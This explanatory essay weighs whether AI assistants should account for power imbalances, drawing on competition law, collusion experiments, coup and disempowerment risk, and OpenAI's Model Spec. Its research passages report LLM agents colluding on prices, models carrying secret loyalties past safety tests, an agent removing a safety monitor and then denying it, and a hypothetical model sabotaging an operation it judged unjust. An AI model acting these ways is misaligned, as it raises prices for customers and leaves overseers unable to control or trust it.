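An equally efficient rival would lose money on every tin it sold in competition with the dominant maker, although that maker earns $4 a tin. European law would not normally restrict the small maker's rebate, but it presumes that the dominant maker's rebate distorts competition, because customers get it only if they buy everything from that maker. The dominant maker can submit evidence that its rebate does not distort competition, sometimes including a calculation like this one.

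The calculation depends heavily on how many tins the company could realistically buy elsewhere, and the rival breaks even at about 333. The Commission accepts that such estimates are often uncertain, and it does not always require the test. In some digital markets, for example, no equally efficient rival could emerge, and even a less efficient one may restrain the dominant firm. The law firm Freshfields objects that the guidelines aim to make it easier for the Commission to intervene, rather than neutrally summarize the case law. They are still milder than the 2024 draft, according to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026).

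American law is narrower. It allows a firm to be a monopoly but forbids it from gaining or keeping that position through predatory or exclusionary conduct, as the United States and Federal Trade Commission explained in a brief to the Supreme Court. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Court required anyone alleging predatory pricing to show that the prices were below cost and that the seller could later recover its losses. According to *Specific Forms of Monopolizing Conduct*, the Court reasoned that above-cost prices usually reflect a more efficient firm, and that judges who tried to catch the exceptions might discourage honest price cuts. The Court repeated this worry about mistaken findings in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004).

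An American court that saw the paint rebate as a simple price cut would probably compare $18 with $14 and allow it. But a rebate can be more than a price cut. Eaton, which had about 80% of North American sales of heavy truck transmissions, offered rebates to the four main truck makers if they bought a set share of their transmissions from it, generally 85% to 95%, according to *Price-Cost Tests in Antitrust Analysis of Single Product Loyalty Contracts*. Eaton argued that its contracts were lawful because its prices were above cost, but a jury found against it. In *ZF Meritor LLC v. Eaton Corporation* (2012), Judge Fisher explains that the appeal court upheld that finding because low prices were not the main way the contracts excluded rivals.

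Both systems resemble a threshold rule. Officials ignore most differences in size, and above the threshold they object to particular conduct rather than to strength itself. Unlike an assistant, they can also demand sales records from both sides. But when a paint maker asks for help with a loyalty scheme, the assistant can ask about its market share and warn that different rules apply if the share is large. The warning also helps the paint maker, since European fines can reach 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover. The assistant can also suggest an unconditional discount of $2 a tin. The customer would pay the same $18, and a rival could still compete for 200 tins at a profit.

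### Does advice help the stronger business more?

An AI assistant can widen the gap between businesses if stronger ones make better use of its advice, even when it doesn't suggest ways to shut out competitors. Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested this in a five-month field experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They randomly chose which entrepreneurs received a business assistant powered by GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time, and tracked revenues and profits.

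The final published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant had no detectable effect on average. But it made entrepreneurs who started out doing badly do nearly 10% worse, while those who started out doing well may have gained more than 15%. If those percentages applied to monthly profits, a shop making $400 would go up to $460, and a shop making $200 would drop to $180.

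In an earlier version, Otis and colleagues put the loss for weaker businesses at about 8%. The AI Institute at Harvard Business School describes a study of "over 300" entrepreneurs, but that figure may count only those who received the assistant. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger than the evidence for a gain among stronger businesses, which Otis and colleagues present only as a possibility in the published version.

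Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Giving stronger businesses worse advice would therefore have helped the weaker ones only where the two were competing for the same customers. An assistant might help more by asking about the business first, suggesting fewer things, and proposing a cheap trial before the owner spends money, though the experiment did not test these changes. Newer models may also give fewer suggestions that can hurt a struggling shop, but they still have to rely on the owner's description of it.

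More recent studies mostly look at who starts a business. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) examined more than 12.8 million new firms in China and found that, after ChatGPT's release, more firms were started in places with stronger AI expertise. Small firms and first-time founders accounted for all of the increase. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) found that more people started businesses alone, without a matching rise in high-quality ventures. Neither study assigned AI at random, but both suggest that it helps newcomers enter a market. This is compatible with the Kenyan result, since many of those newcomers may then struggle against established firms.

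### One adviser for several rivals

Suppose four landlords own most of the apartments in a neighbourhood and all ask the same assistant what rent to charge. Conflict-of-interest rules for lawyers would focus on protecting each landlord's secrets, but the tenants, who are nobody's clients, are most at risk. If the advice leads the landlords to charge $50 a month more for each of their combined 10,000 apartments, all four are content and their tenants pay an extra $6 million a year.

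Software that advises competing companies can help them raise prices together if it draws on their private data. RealPage, an American software company, recommended rents to landlords using data that included their competitors' private figures. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) describes the allegation that this let landlords raise rents together without contacting each other, which is known as hub-and-spoke collusion. In November 2025, RealPage agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to a proposed settlement with the US Justice Department that would stop it using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. A month earlier, New York had banned landlords from setting rents with software that gathers and analyses data from several owners and then recommends prices.

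Keeping conversations separate prevents an assistant from passing secrets between competitors, but prices can rise even when no secrets are shared. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of AI pricing agents in a simulated market. Each agent saw the prices that both had charged and was told to maximise long-term profit. Nobody told the agents to cooperate, and they could not message each other, yet they quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. The result also held with GPT-5.2.

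Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices and profits. When the instructions repeated the emphasis on long-term profit, the agents earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. The researchers also replaced some agents' written reasoning with passages about avoiding price wars, and those agents then charged more, so reasoning about price wars was part of the cause of the high prices.

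Having rival sellers use different AI models did not reliably reduce collusive pricing in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), which tested markets of four sellers using the cheapest models from four developers. Each unit cost 1.00 to make, the competitive price was 1.33, and a monopolist controlling all four sellers would have charged 2.05. Markets run entirely by Claude models captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopolist would have made, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. The GPT markets captured none, but only because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Among the mixed markets, only the one with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

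These are simple markets with artificial customers, and Lee set the models to do as little reasoning as possible. Lee cites some evidence from real markets, though for older pricing software. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a two-station market adopted such software, but not when only one did.

The law deals better with competitors who share information than with competitors whose assistants develop similar habits. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and two landlords whose assistants separately learn not to undercut each other may not have made one. New York's ban probably would not cover an assistant that works only from each landlord's own figures. Companies still have to understand the tools they use. As Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, said in 2026, "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted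 in Fish and colleagues).

This evidence also counts against weighing power imbalances in ordinary price competition. In Lee's market, a seller who cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 raises its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and reduces each rival's to 0.08. If an assistant advised against the cut to protect a smaller rival, customers would pay more. If it gave every large firm the same advice, it would help keep prices high across the market, as a cartel does.

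Telling an assistant not to collude may not be enough. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which a written prohibition did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) studied simulated firms that chose how much to produce, and found prices up to 200% above the competitive level. Forcing a few dominant agents to make the most profitable response to their rivals' behaviour disrupted the collusion. A developer could test its own models for collusion and train them to compete. But if it acted alone, its business customers might earn less than they would with another developer's assistant, which would give them a reason to switch.

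## When an advantage becomes a dangerous concentration of power

Landlords who use shared software to raise rents take money from their tenants, but prosecutors can still sue them, legislators can ban the software, and rivals can undercut them. Other gains weaken the people who could undo them. A governing party that picks the judges who will hear complaints about it, or a company that buys the newspaper that was investigating it, also gains some protection against later challenges.

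### Power that nobody can check

Republican philosophers, whose tradition is much older than the American party, call unchecked power over other people domination. The liberal philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought of a free choice as one in which every door is open. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Philip Pettit (2024) explains domination by adding a doorkeeper who can shut any door at will. Even if a friendly doorkeeper lets everybody through, they still depend on the doorkeeper's goodwill.

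In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) define a person as free in a choice to the extent that nobody else has the "uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily" in it. Interference includes deception and penalties as well as force, and the ability reduces the person's freedom even if its holder never uses it.

Suppose a landlord may end any tenancy at a month's notice without giving a reason. A tenant whose children go to the school across the road decides not to mention the damp, even though the landlord has threatened nobody and may be perfectly kind. A law that required a good reason for eviction, and a court to check it, would reduce the landlord's domination of the tenant while leaving the landlord just as rich. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes the aim as making the master "less of a master" rather than a better one.

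Domination therefore differs from a power imbalance. Pettit accepts that some people will own private planes, as long as everyone can look others in the eye without reason to fear their power to interfere. He proposes a "tough-luck test" for governments, under which people who lose a vote should have reason to think they were unlucky and the system was not rigged against them. Tenants who lose a council vote on housing inspections by 5–4 can look for a better candidate next time. If the five winners then cancel the next election, the tenants can no longer attribute their defeat to luck.

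Some critics think domination is just the risk of interference. If a kind landlord and a strict law both leave a tenant with a 1% chance of eviction, the tenant seems equally secure under either. Republican theorists reply that the kind landlord is still a master. In practice, the landlord may also sell the building to someone less kind. This matters when writing an assistant's rules, because a user's good intentions are hard to verify and may not last.

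Thomas Simpson objects that domination is inescapable. Any group of neighbours could gang up on someone despite the law, and a people strong enough to control its government could also crush any one of its members. Pettit answers that the people could muster the general support they need only when their complaint is against the government. This answer is less reassuring for an unpopular minority. Parents also have a good deal of unchecked power over small children, and few people would want to abolish it. A rule against helping anyone gain any unchecked power would be unworkable, so whoever writes the rule has to decide how much is too much.

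### The people who can refuse

In August 1991, Soviet officials who had launched a coup ordered the Alpha Group, an elite military unit, to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. William MacAskill and Tom Davidson (2026) use this example in *The importance of AI character* to illustrate how much can depend on the people who receive an order.

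In the 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. Their main argument has five steps.

1. Seizing a country illegally takes a great deal of work. Somebody has to plan it, watch opponents, control the streets and keep the government running afterwards.
2. Until now, people have had to do that work, and enough of them can defeat the plan by refusing, leaking it or changing sides.
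3. Sufficiently advanced AI, including military robots, could do most or all of it.
4. AI systems will refuse only if someone has built them to refuse, and whoever controls them may prefer that they obey.
5. A very small group, or even one person, could therefore carry out a coup that would have failed for lack of support.

The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to that person alone. Someone at an AI company could train models with a secret loyalty that pass safety tests and reveal that loyalty only after an army has deployed them. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for weapons, hacking, strategy and persuasion.

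A plot is harder to carry out when it needs more people to cooperate. Suppose it needs 50 people, each with a 95% chance of going along, and a single refusal would stop it. If they decide independently, the plot succeeds about 8% of the time. If AI takes over 45 of the jobs and always obeys, the chance rises to 77%. Real people influence each other, so their decisions would not be independent, but copies of one AI model are likely to be far more alike than 45 people, so a plotter who finds a way around one copy's refusal can probably get around the others' too.

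People are also an unreliable check on attempts to seize power. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. Their count leaves out coups that plotters never attempted because they expected too many people to refuse, so it probably understates how many coups refusal prevents. Still, an AI system that reliably refused could be a better safeguard than a conscript who is afraid to disobey.

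Building such a system takes more than telling it to obey the law. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a general who asks an AI system to prepare a new regiment loyal only to him and able to break the law. If the system obeys the law itself but has no rule against creating AI systems that don't, it may do what he asks.

MacAskill and Davidson also consider the objection that an AI system's character will hardly matter, because armies may buy models that never refuse, and determined users can divide up a task, trick the model or retrain it. They reply that competition leaves developers some freedom, especially over how models behave in rare events. Constitutional crises are so uncommon that few customers will choose a model for how it behaves in one, so a developer can add a refusal without losing much business. This reply is convincing for ordinary commercial customers but less so for a government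 that wants an obedient army, because that government would see the refusal as a defect. The refusal also offers little protection if plotters can download a capable model and retrain it to comply.

The argument concerns future systems, and a coup today would still need many people. But the check provided by needing their cooperation could weaken well before AI replaces every soldier. If an intelligence service replaces 900 of its 1,000 analysts with AI, far fewer people could notice that everyone on a surveillance list belongs to the opposition.

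### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower route that needs no plot. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people's work, money and cooperation, which gives those who run them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI takes over the work, that reason weakens, and so do deliberate methods such as strikes.

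Taxes show how this might happen. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, including $70 billion from taxes on wages. A policy that cuts wages by a tenth costs it $7 billion. If AI does most of the work and wage taxes bring in only $10 billion, the same policy costs it $1 billion. There are as many voters as before, but ministers have lost most of one financial reason to keep them prosperous.

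Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can pay less attention to their citizens. But Norway has a great deal of oil money and is still a democracy, as it was before it found the oil. That suggests strong institutions can survive such a change. Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in its army, though. No country has yet reached the point where the state needs very little from its people, so we don't know what would happen then.

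Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters may fail to notice or stop their loss of influence, because fast economic growth could hide it and companies profiting from AI could spend some of their profits on shaping policy and opinion. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution will reliably correct another. A government could tax AI companies and give the money to people who have lost their jobs, but those people would then depend on the government for their income while contributing little to its revenue. Redistribution could still be worthwhile, but it would make control of the government matter more.

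*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But mass unemployment might cause enough unrest, or a large enough fall in spending, to halt investment in AI. An interruption would help most, though, if it came while people still had enough influence to change course.

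Kulveit and colleagues make a plausible case that people could lose influence this way, but they do not show how likely it is. Their further claim that this could lead to human extinction depends on many more things going wrong. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this loss of influence.

An assistant's refusals would do little to prevent people from gradually losing power to institutions. A company's request for help automating its accounts department is lawful and useful, and it barely affects the balance of power between people and institutions. Kulveit and colleagues note that society can drift away from what people want even while every AI system follows its instructions correctly. Refusals are a better safeguard against a coup, because somebody has to ask for particular acts that are plainly wrong.

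### Five tests for dangerous power

Pettit describes three kinds of control that citizens need over a government. Laws and divided powers restrain officials, a free press and open courts let people challenge them, and elections let people replace them. An older entry by Pettit, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), also lists limited terms of office. A rule-writer can turn these into five tests:

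- **Size:** How many people would the gain affect, and how much of their lives?
- **Reversibility:** Will there be another chance to undo it, and how soon?
- **Lawful process:** Does the plan follow rules that its beneficiaries can't rewrite alone?
- **Openness:** Would the plan still work if the people it affects knew about it?
- **Response:** Could courts, voters or rivals still stop the winner from abusing the gain?

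None of the five tests depends on who is richer. A billionaire's honest campaign for mayor could pass them all, while a penniless group planning to abolish elections would fail most of them. The response test matters most, because it comes closest to what Pettit means by domination. A party that wins 70% of a parliament's seats in a fair election has made a huge gain, but voters can take it back. The size test mainly helps show whether the other answers are worth worrying about.

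Here is how the tests might apply to three invented cases: a landlords' association campaigning for a majority on a city council, a merger of two national broadcasters, and a president who wants to postpone the election that would end their term.

| Test | City council campaign | Media merger | Postponed election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Five of nine seats | Half the national audience for television news | The whole national government |
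| Reversibility | Another election in four years | A forced sale is possible but slow | No fixed date for another vote |
| Lawful process | Ordinary election rules | Review by regulators | A decree that the constitution does not allow |
| Openness | Published spending | Public filings, but perhaps private side deals | Secret until the announcement |
| Response | Voters, courts and rivals | Regulators and rivals, but fewer independent newsrooms | Courts, if the president obeys them |

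The assistant should help with the council campaign as it would with any other. If the landlords win, they may weaken housing inspections, which could hurt tenants badly, but tenants can campaign against them at the next election. The answer changes if the new majority asks for a district map that would let it keep five seats with only 40% of the vote, because the purpose of that map is to stop voters from voting the majority out. This holds even though the map affects only one city and may be lawful.

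The merger is harder to judge. A competition regulator might approve it because advertisers would still have plenty of choice, but a test of market dominance could miss the political danger that the merged company would influence what voters know about the politicians who regulate it. Pettit thinks that free citizenship requires some limits on who controls the mass media, and British ministers can order a separate review of whether a media merger would leave too few independent owners. An assistant can reasonably help prepare an honest application, since the review is one of the checks that the tests are meant to protect. It should refuse to help hide a promise of friendly coverage made to the minister who decides.

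Some postponements are legitimate. In 2020, because of the pandemic, New Zealand postponed its general election by four weeks and the British Parliament delayed England's local elections by a year. Both decisions were public and lawful and set a new date, and courts and opposition parties could still challenge the government. The invented president's postponement meets none of these conditions. An assistant can explain to the president's staff, or anyone else, what the constitution says about delaying a vote, but it should refuse to draft the decree or plan how to keep protesters away from the capital.

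Sometimes the law is in dispute. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, a version of MacAskill and Davidson's essay, imagines a head of state who issues an order that may or may not be legal while the branches of government disagree. An assistant can't settle this case by the test of lawful process, but it can still use the test of reversibility. It could help all sides prepare their arguments for the courts and decline to help with anything that would settle the matter by force before they rule.

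### Small steps that add up

A government can also escape correction gradually, through measures that look ordinary on their own. From 2012, Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. Many professions retire people at 62, but the change forced out many senior judges at once. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele calls a state assembled from such parts a "Frankenstate", because each part may exist in a healthy democracy but the combination is monstrous.

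When a government removes the checks on its power one at a time, the early steps can look harmless if each is judged separately. Suppose courts, voters, journalists and rival parties each have an independent 50% chance of stopping a particular abuse. The abuse gets past all four about 6% of the time. If the government disables them one by one, that chance rises to 12.5%, 25%, 50% and finally 100%. Disabling the first adds about 6 percentage points, while disabling the last adds 50. An assistant that objects only to large increases will not object until only one or two checks remain.

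An assistant asked to help with one of a series of changes should compare the result with how things stood before the first change, as far as it knows. When someone asks for a bill on judges' retirement, the assistant can consider whether the same government has recently taken over the broadcasting regulator. It can still help with the bill if the change applies only to future judges, or if the government has no say in choosing their replacements. This approach can also go wrong, because an assistant can imagine a path from almost any reform to tyranny. An elected government is entitled to change many laws, including some that help it. The assistant should give more weight to evidence that several changes weaken the same checks than to speculation about where one change might lead.

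The assistant will often see only one step. Different officials may ask for the judges' bill, the broadcasting rules and the new election map, months apart and through different products. The developer could look for patterns across conversations, but that would mean watching what governments and opposition parties ask for, which would give the developer another kind of power.

### The developer as doorkeeper

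If an assistant refuses to help with a coup, its developer has blocked something terrible, but it has also shown that it can decide which political projects get help. If advanced AI arrives quickly, MacAskill and Davidson write, the leading developers would be like companies that choose who gets hired for humanity's entire future workforce. Once governments, parties and newspapers depend on that workforce, a developer that can withdraw it at will is very like Pettit's doorkeeper, even if it never uses the power. The developer could also train its models to refuse to help with any power grab except its own.

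Pettit argues that people need protection from the governments that protect them, and that limiting what a government can decide alone provides it. The same approach suits AI developers. A developer can publish in advance what its models will refuse, and apply those rules equally to governments, oppositions and its own executives. A narrow rule also leaves the developer less discretion than weighing the power imbalance in every request would. If the assistant refuses only to help people escape the control of courts and elections, the rule doesn't affect most political and commercial activity.

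Anything the assistant does beyond refusing also matters. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a model that reasonably believes a military operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses the developer of building an ideological weapon and switches to a competitor's model that simply follows instructions. As with a landlord's letter, an open refusal would have left the final decision with people.

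MacAskill and Davidson would like developers to agree on the rules beforehand with "a broad coalition of those with hard power", an approach they call compromise alignment. This could reassure a government that fears a rival's AI, and rules with support from several parties would be harder to dismiss as one company's politics. But people who already have hard power may agree on rules that help them keep it. Pettit's account suggests that citizens should also be able to change the rules, though not in ways that let one group reduce everyone else's control.

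Competition between developers gives campaigns some protection from a biased assistant, but it also gives someone plotting to seize power more chances to find a model that will help. This trade-off was weaker when plotters relied on soldiers, because no one company employed them all and a plotter still needed many of them to agree. Developers could come closer to that situation by all refusing a short list of requests, such as help with cancelling elections or disobeying courts, while continuing to differ on everything else.

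## What published rules ask of assistants, and the case for changing them

OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) sets a short list of red lines that no one may cross with its models, including persecution, mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation and "eroding participation in civic processes". These would probably rule out helping a president cancel an election. They rarely apply to everyday contests, such as a landlord writing to a tenant, so the rest of the Spec matters more there.

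Google, Meta and xAI also publish rules, but the ones most relevant to contests cover what users may do rather than how a model should behave. The comparison below leaves out Anthropic's constitution.

### Five values and an order of authority

The first Model Spec appeared in May 2024, and the version of 29 October 2026 is the eighth. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the latest rewrite was made because models need to understand human intentions and values, since instructions do not cover every situation. The Spec now has five headings: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, explains that the model should grasp what people want instead of following their instructions word for word.

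OpenAI presents the five values as a way to handle tensions between the individual's interests and society's, and between an immediate instruction and a longer-term goal, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new Model Spec with the previous one. Competitive advice can raise the first tension, but the values do not settle how much an opposing party's interests should count. When instructions conflict, the model follows a five-level order of authority.

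| Level | What can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nothing in a conversation | Cooperating with human oversight and shutdown |
| System | Only OpenAI | Rules that depend on the user's age |
| Developer | The business that built the product, or OpenAI | A letting agency limits its chatbot to questions about tenancies |
| User | An explicit request | Approaching questions objectively |
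| Guideline | Context alone | Tone |

OpenAI puts as many rules as it can at the bottom level, to avoid being paternalistic. Any user can therefore ask for a one-sided letter and get one. OpenAI lists truthfulness, like objectivity, among the defaults that an explicit request can override. If a user asks for a lie meant for somebody else to read, the assistant may therefore need other grounds to refuse, such as the root-level rules against breaking the law.

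The order of authority does not depend on who is stronger, but it can still favour the stronger party. Suppose the property company builds a chatbot for its tenants on one of OpenAI's models. The company is the developer and the tenant is the user, so the company's instructions outrank the tenant's, within the limits OpenAI sets. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI trusted that developers who restrict their users too much would be less competitive. That is a reasonable expectation for a shopping app, but a tenant cannot switch to another landlord's chatbot halfway through a lease, so the tenant's best protection is to ask ChatGPT separately.

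### People outside the conversation

In the new Spec, human agency means people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The examples that 日本時事新聞 describes concern the user's own agency. In one, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether the user intends an exception, rather than placing the order straight away or refusing. Under the Spec, the model should also avoid turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

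In a contest, increasing one person's ability to act can reduce someone else's, as happened to the bystanders in Yang and colleagues' simulated grid worlds. A tenant who learns the 14-day rule has more agency, but so does a company that learns which wording makes tenants give up. A general instruction to support human agency doesn't specify whose agency the model should put first.

Care comes closer to protecting the opposing party. It covers people who appear in the work or rely on its results, and it requires the model to follow the social and professional norms of the setting. But the norms of negotiation, litigation and business all allow one side to beat the other. These norms would stop the model from insulting the tenant in the company's letter, but probably not from arguing that the tenant should get nothing.

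The Spec also has a rule about side effects, which requires the model to have explicit and specific permission before it does anything that harms other people more than social norms accept. The tenant's loss, however, is the purpose of the company's letter, not a side effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds a similar gap in a nearby root-level rule, which requires the model to treat side effects as real even in a simulation but does not mention direct effects.

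OpenAI moved the main rule on side effects from root to user level in October, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but also cites an AI-generated assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

Newsroom America reports that the model should approach political questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side, and that it should not guess which side the person wants to hear. A candidate, whether a senator or an unknown challenger, can therefore get a partisan speech by asking for one. OpenAI has also promised never to use its own hidden instructions to deliberately make ChatGPT less objective. That matters because a developer could favour one campaign without either candidate noticing, as the example of the two candidates showed.

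Relative power is therefore not a reason for the model to help one side more, although some of the red lines mainly protect people with little power. The company's test of which wording makes the most tenants give up might even violate one of them, OpenAI's ban on "targeted or scaled" manipulation. It is arguable whether the test counts as manipulation, because every sentence in the letters may be true.

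The October 2025 version began from a different emphasis. It described the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers", and put helpfulness and freedom for users first among its general principles. The new version has more to say about other people. Even so, Mowshowitz considers the two similar in philosophy and practice, and reports that the red lines are unchanged. OpenAI has also dropped a section telling the model to love humanity, which it classed as style guidance. Mowshowitz thinks that was a mistake. (A smaller revision came between the two, in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), it dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and the model's descriptions of its own abilities.)

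### Why OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the public good

OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, but the company explained in March 2026 that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If the models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It says it values people's autonomy and intellectual freedom too much for that. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business ethically.

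The October Spec also argues, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a model replaces human judgment with its own when it privately decides what a person "really" wants or "what future society should choose". The model may point out a consequence the user has overlooked, but it must then leave the decision to the user.

This is close to Pepper's fear of an oligarchy of lawyers, and is a strong argument against an assistant that quietly judges every dispute. One could reply that OpenAI already makes moral judgments for everyone when it writes its root-level rules. Letting the company with 8,000 apartments use the model as freely as its tenants do is also a moral choice. OpenAI could answer that its firm rules are few and that anyone can read them. It argues that published rules help people coordinate even when they disagree, and that changes to them have to be explicit.

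But that answer would support a published rule about power imbalances just as well as one that ignores them. If the Spec stated that the model will not design a system to discourage thousands of people from making valid claims, users could read the rule and object to it. OpenAI's reasoning is a strong objection to having the model use its own judgment to weigh power imbalances in every conversation, but a much weaker objection to a written threshold rule.

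### Usage policies and other developers' rules

OpenAI's usage policies apply to its customers rather than its models, and they are much stricter about politics than the Model Spec. The version that took effect on 29 October 2025 forbids political campaigning and lobbying as well as election interference. Read literally, it rules out help for both the senator and the challenger, which in the earlier example helped the senator most. It would also bar the tenants' union from drafting its amendment with ChatGPT, while the landlords' association could pay a lobbyist to write one.

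The ban's scope is unclear. A tenant who writes to a senator about deposits is lobbying in the everyday sense, and forbidding that would be odd. An earlier version gave campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups as an example, which suggests that OpenAI worried more about targeted messages than about one person's letter. Banning automated campaigns while leaving individuals free to write would fit that worry better.

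The other developers' policies concentrate on deception and harm:

- **Google:** The December 2024 version of its policy on generative AI forbids misleading claims about government or democratic processes that are meant to deceive. During the 2024 elections, Google also stopped Gemini from answering many election questions, whoever asked them.
- **Meta:** The policy for Llama, a family of models that people can download, forbids disinformation, impersonation without consent and fake online engagement. In 2023, Meta barred political advertisers from the generative AI tools in its advertising system.
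- **xAI:** The January 2025 policy lets people use its Grok models as they see fit, provided they obey the law, do not harm people and respect the safeguards.

None of these policies makes relative power a reason to help one side more or less. A tenants' union that invents 4,000 supporters breaks Meta's rules just as a landlords' association would. That is a sensible way to treat deception, but the rules don't cover honest help that widens a gap in power.

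Published rules are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the update, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published statements about how they should behave and found inconsistencies of up to 20%, though those models are now old. Besides breaking published rules, a model could also favour weaker parties when no published rule tells it to.

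### The case for prosocial drives

Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* (2026) argues that developers should ask more of their models than the Model Spec requires. Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill and Davidson work, wants AI to have prosocial drives, which are trained tendencies to help people other than the user, beyond refusing to do harm. The paper compares these drives to the habits of a lorry driver who stops at a car crash even though it will delay the delivery. They may make the AI slightly less helpful to its user, but the AI would not try to do the greatest good with every task.

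The argument starts from what decent people do at work without being asked. A city planner designing a housing development mentions the flood risk and suggests better drainage. A contractor reports that a flaw in a government project could endanger the public. If AI systems take over much of this work and only do what their users request, society loses these small contributions. The loss could be very large once AI helps to run research organisations, plan political strategy and design institutions. Forethought thinks that giving AI systems prosocial drives could then reduce the risk of war, biological weapons and extreme concentrations of power.

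Forethought also gives two weaker reasons. A model trained only to obey might adopt the character of a sociopath, since few other people in its training data care only about whoever gives them orders. And a model that cares about AI safety might do better research on it. Forethought is unsure about the first reason and calls the second speculative.

This view is closer to OpenAI's than it looks. Under the October Spec, the model could probably mention the flood risk too, since it may raise consequences that a user has overlooked. The two views differ when helping outsiders would leave the user worse off. Forethought would sometimes accept that if the user loses only a little, whereas OpenAI wants the model to serve its principals within firm limits.

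### Would the drives give developers too much influence?

A company that trains its models to do good also decides what counts as good. It could overlook other legitimate views, or use that training to turn public opinion against regulation it dislikes.

Forethought proposes two safeguards. Drives should be uncontroversial, which rules out, for example, looking for opportunities to expand or restrict access to abortion. Developers should also publish the drives and train models to describe them honestly when asked. To decide what is uncontroversial, Forethought suggests imagining that we could ask all users how models should behave in every situation, including when other people are using them. Users might then want models to nudge people towards actions that benefit everyone.

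Openness is a more practical safeguard than agreement, because outsiders can compare a published drive with what a model does, while agreement is harder to find. In another of Forethought's examples, a financial adviser suggests that a client leave money to charity and explains the tax consequences. Many people would welcome that suggestion, but the client's children might not. Forethought acknowledges that much more needs to be said about where to draw the line, and until then developers will draw it themselves.

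### Would the drives make AI seek power?

A model that wants people to flourish might conclude that it could help them more if it were in charge. The same danger arises with many other goals, because power is useful for achieving almost anything. Forethought takes the danger seriously and offers several ways to reduce it:

- train virtues and simple rules, such as "proactively flag large risks", instead of goals that the model tries to maximise;
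- make each drive active only in situations that call for it, so that different copies of the model have less reason to work together;
- rank the drives below honesty, obedience to the law and human control;
- give the drives less training on long tasks than helpfulness gets;
- write them into the instructions that a model receives, where people can read them, instead of training them into the model.

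Each of these also gives up some of the benefit. For example, a rule about large risks may not help in a situation nobody anticipated. Forethought thinks the tradeoff is worthwhile, and suggests that humans and separate AI systems could work out which habits do the most good, so that the deployed model doesn't have to.

Prosocial drives would also make a model's misbehavior harder to interpret, a drawback Forethought calls real. If a model without these drives sabotages research, its developer has clear evidence that something is badly wrong, but a model with them may have thought it was protecting the public. Forethought's main answer is to give a ban on deception and sabotage strict priority over the drives. It would also consider leaving the drives out of models that developers use internally to build and test new AI, where a hidden fault could do the most damage.

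Both problems are worse for a drive to correct power imbalances. A model that aimed to make people more equal would have a reason to acquire power over the strong, and its aim would apply in nearly every contest. The evidence would also be harder to interpret. If the company receives a weak letter, the cause could be poor writing, political bias or sympathy for the tenant. A rule such as "tell users when they seem to have missed a legal deadline" has neither drawback, because it applies in few situations and anyone can check whether the model followed it.

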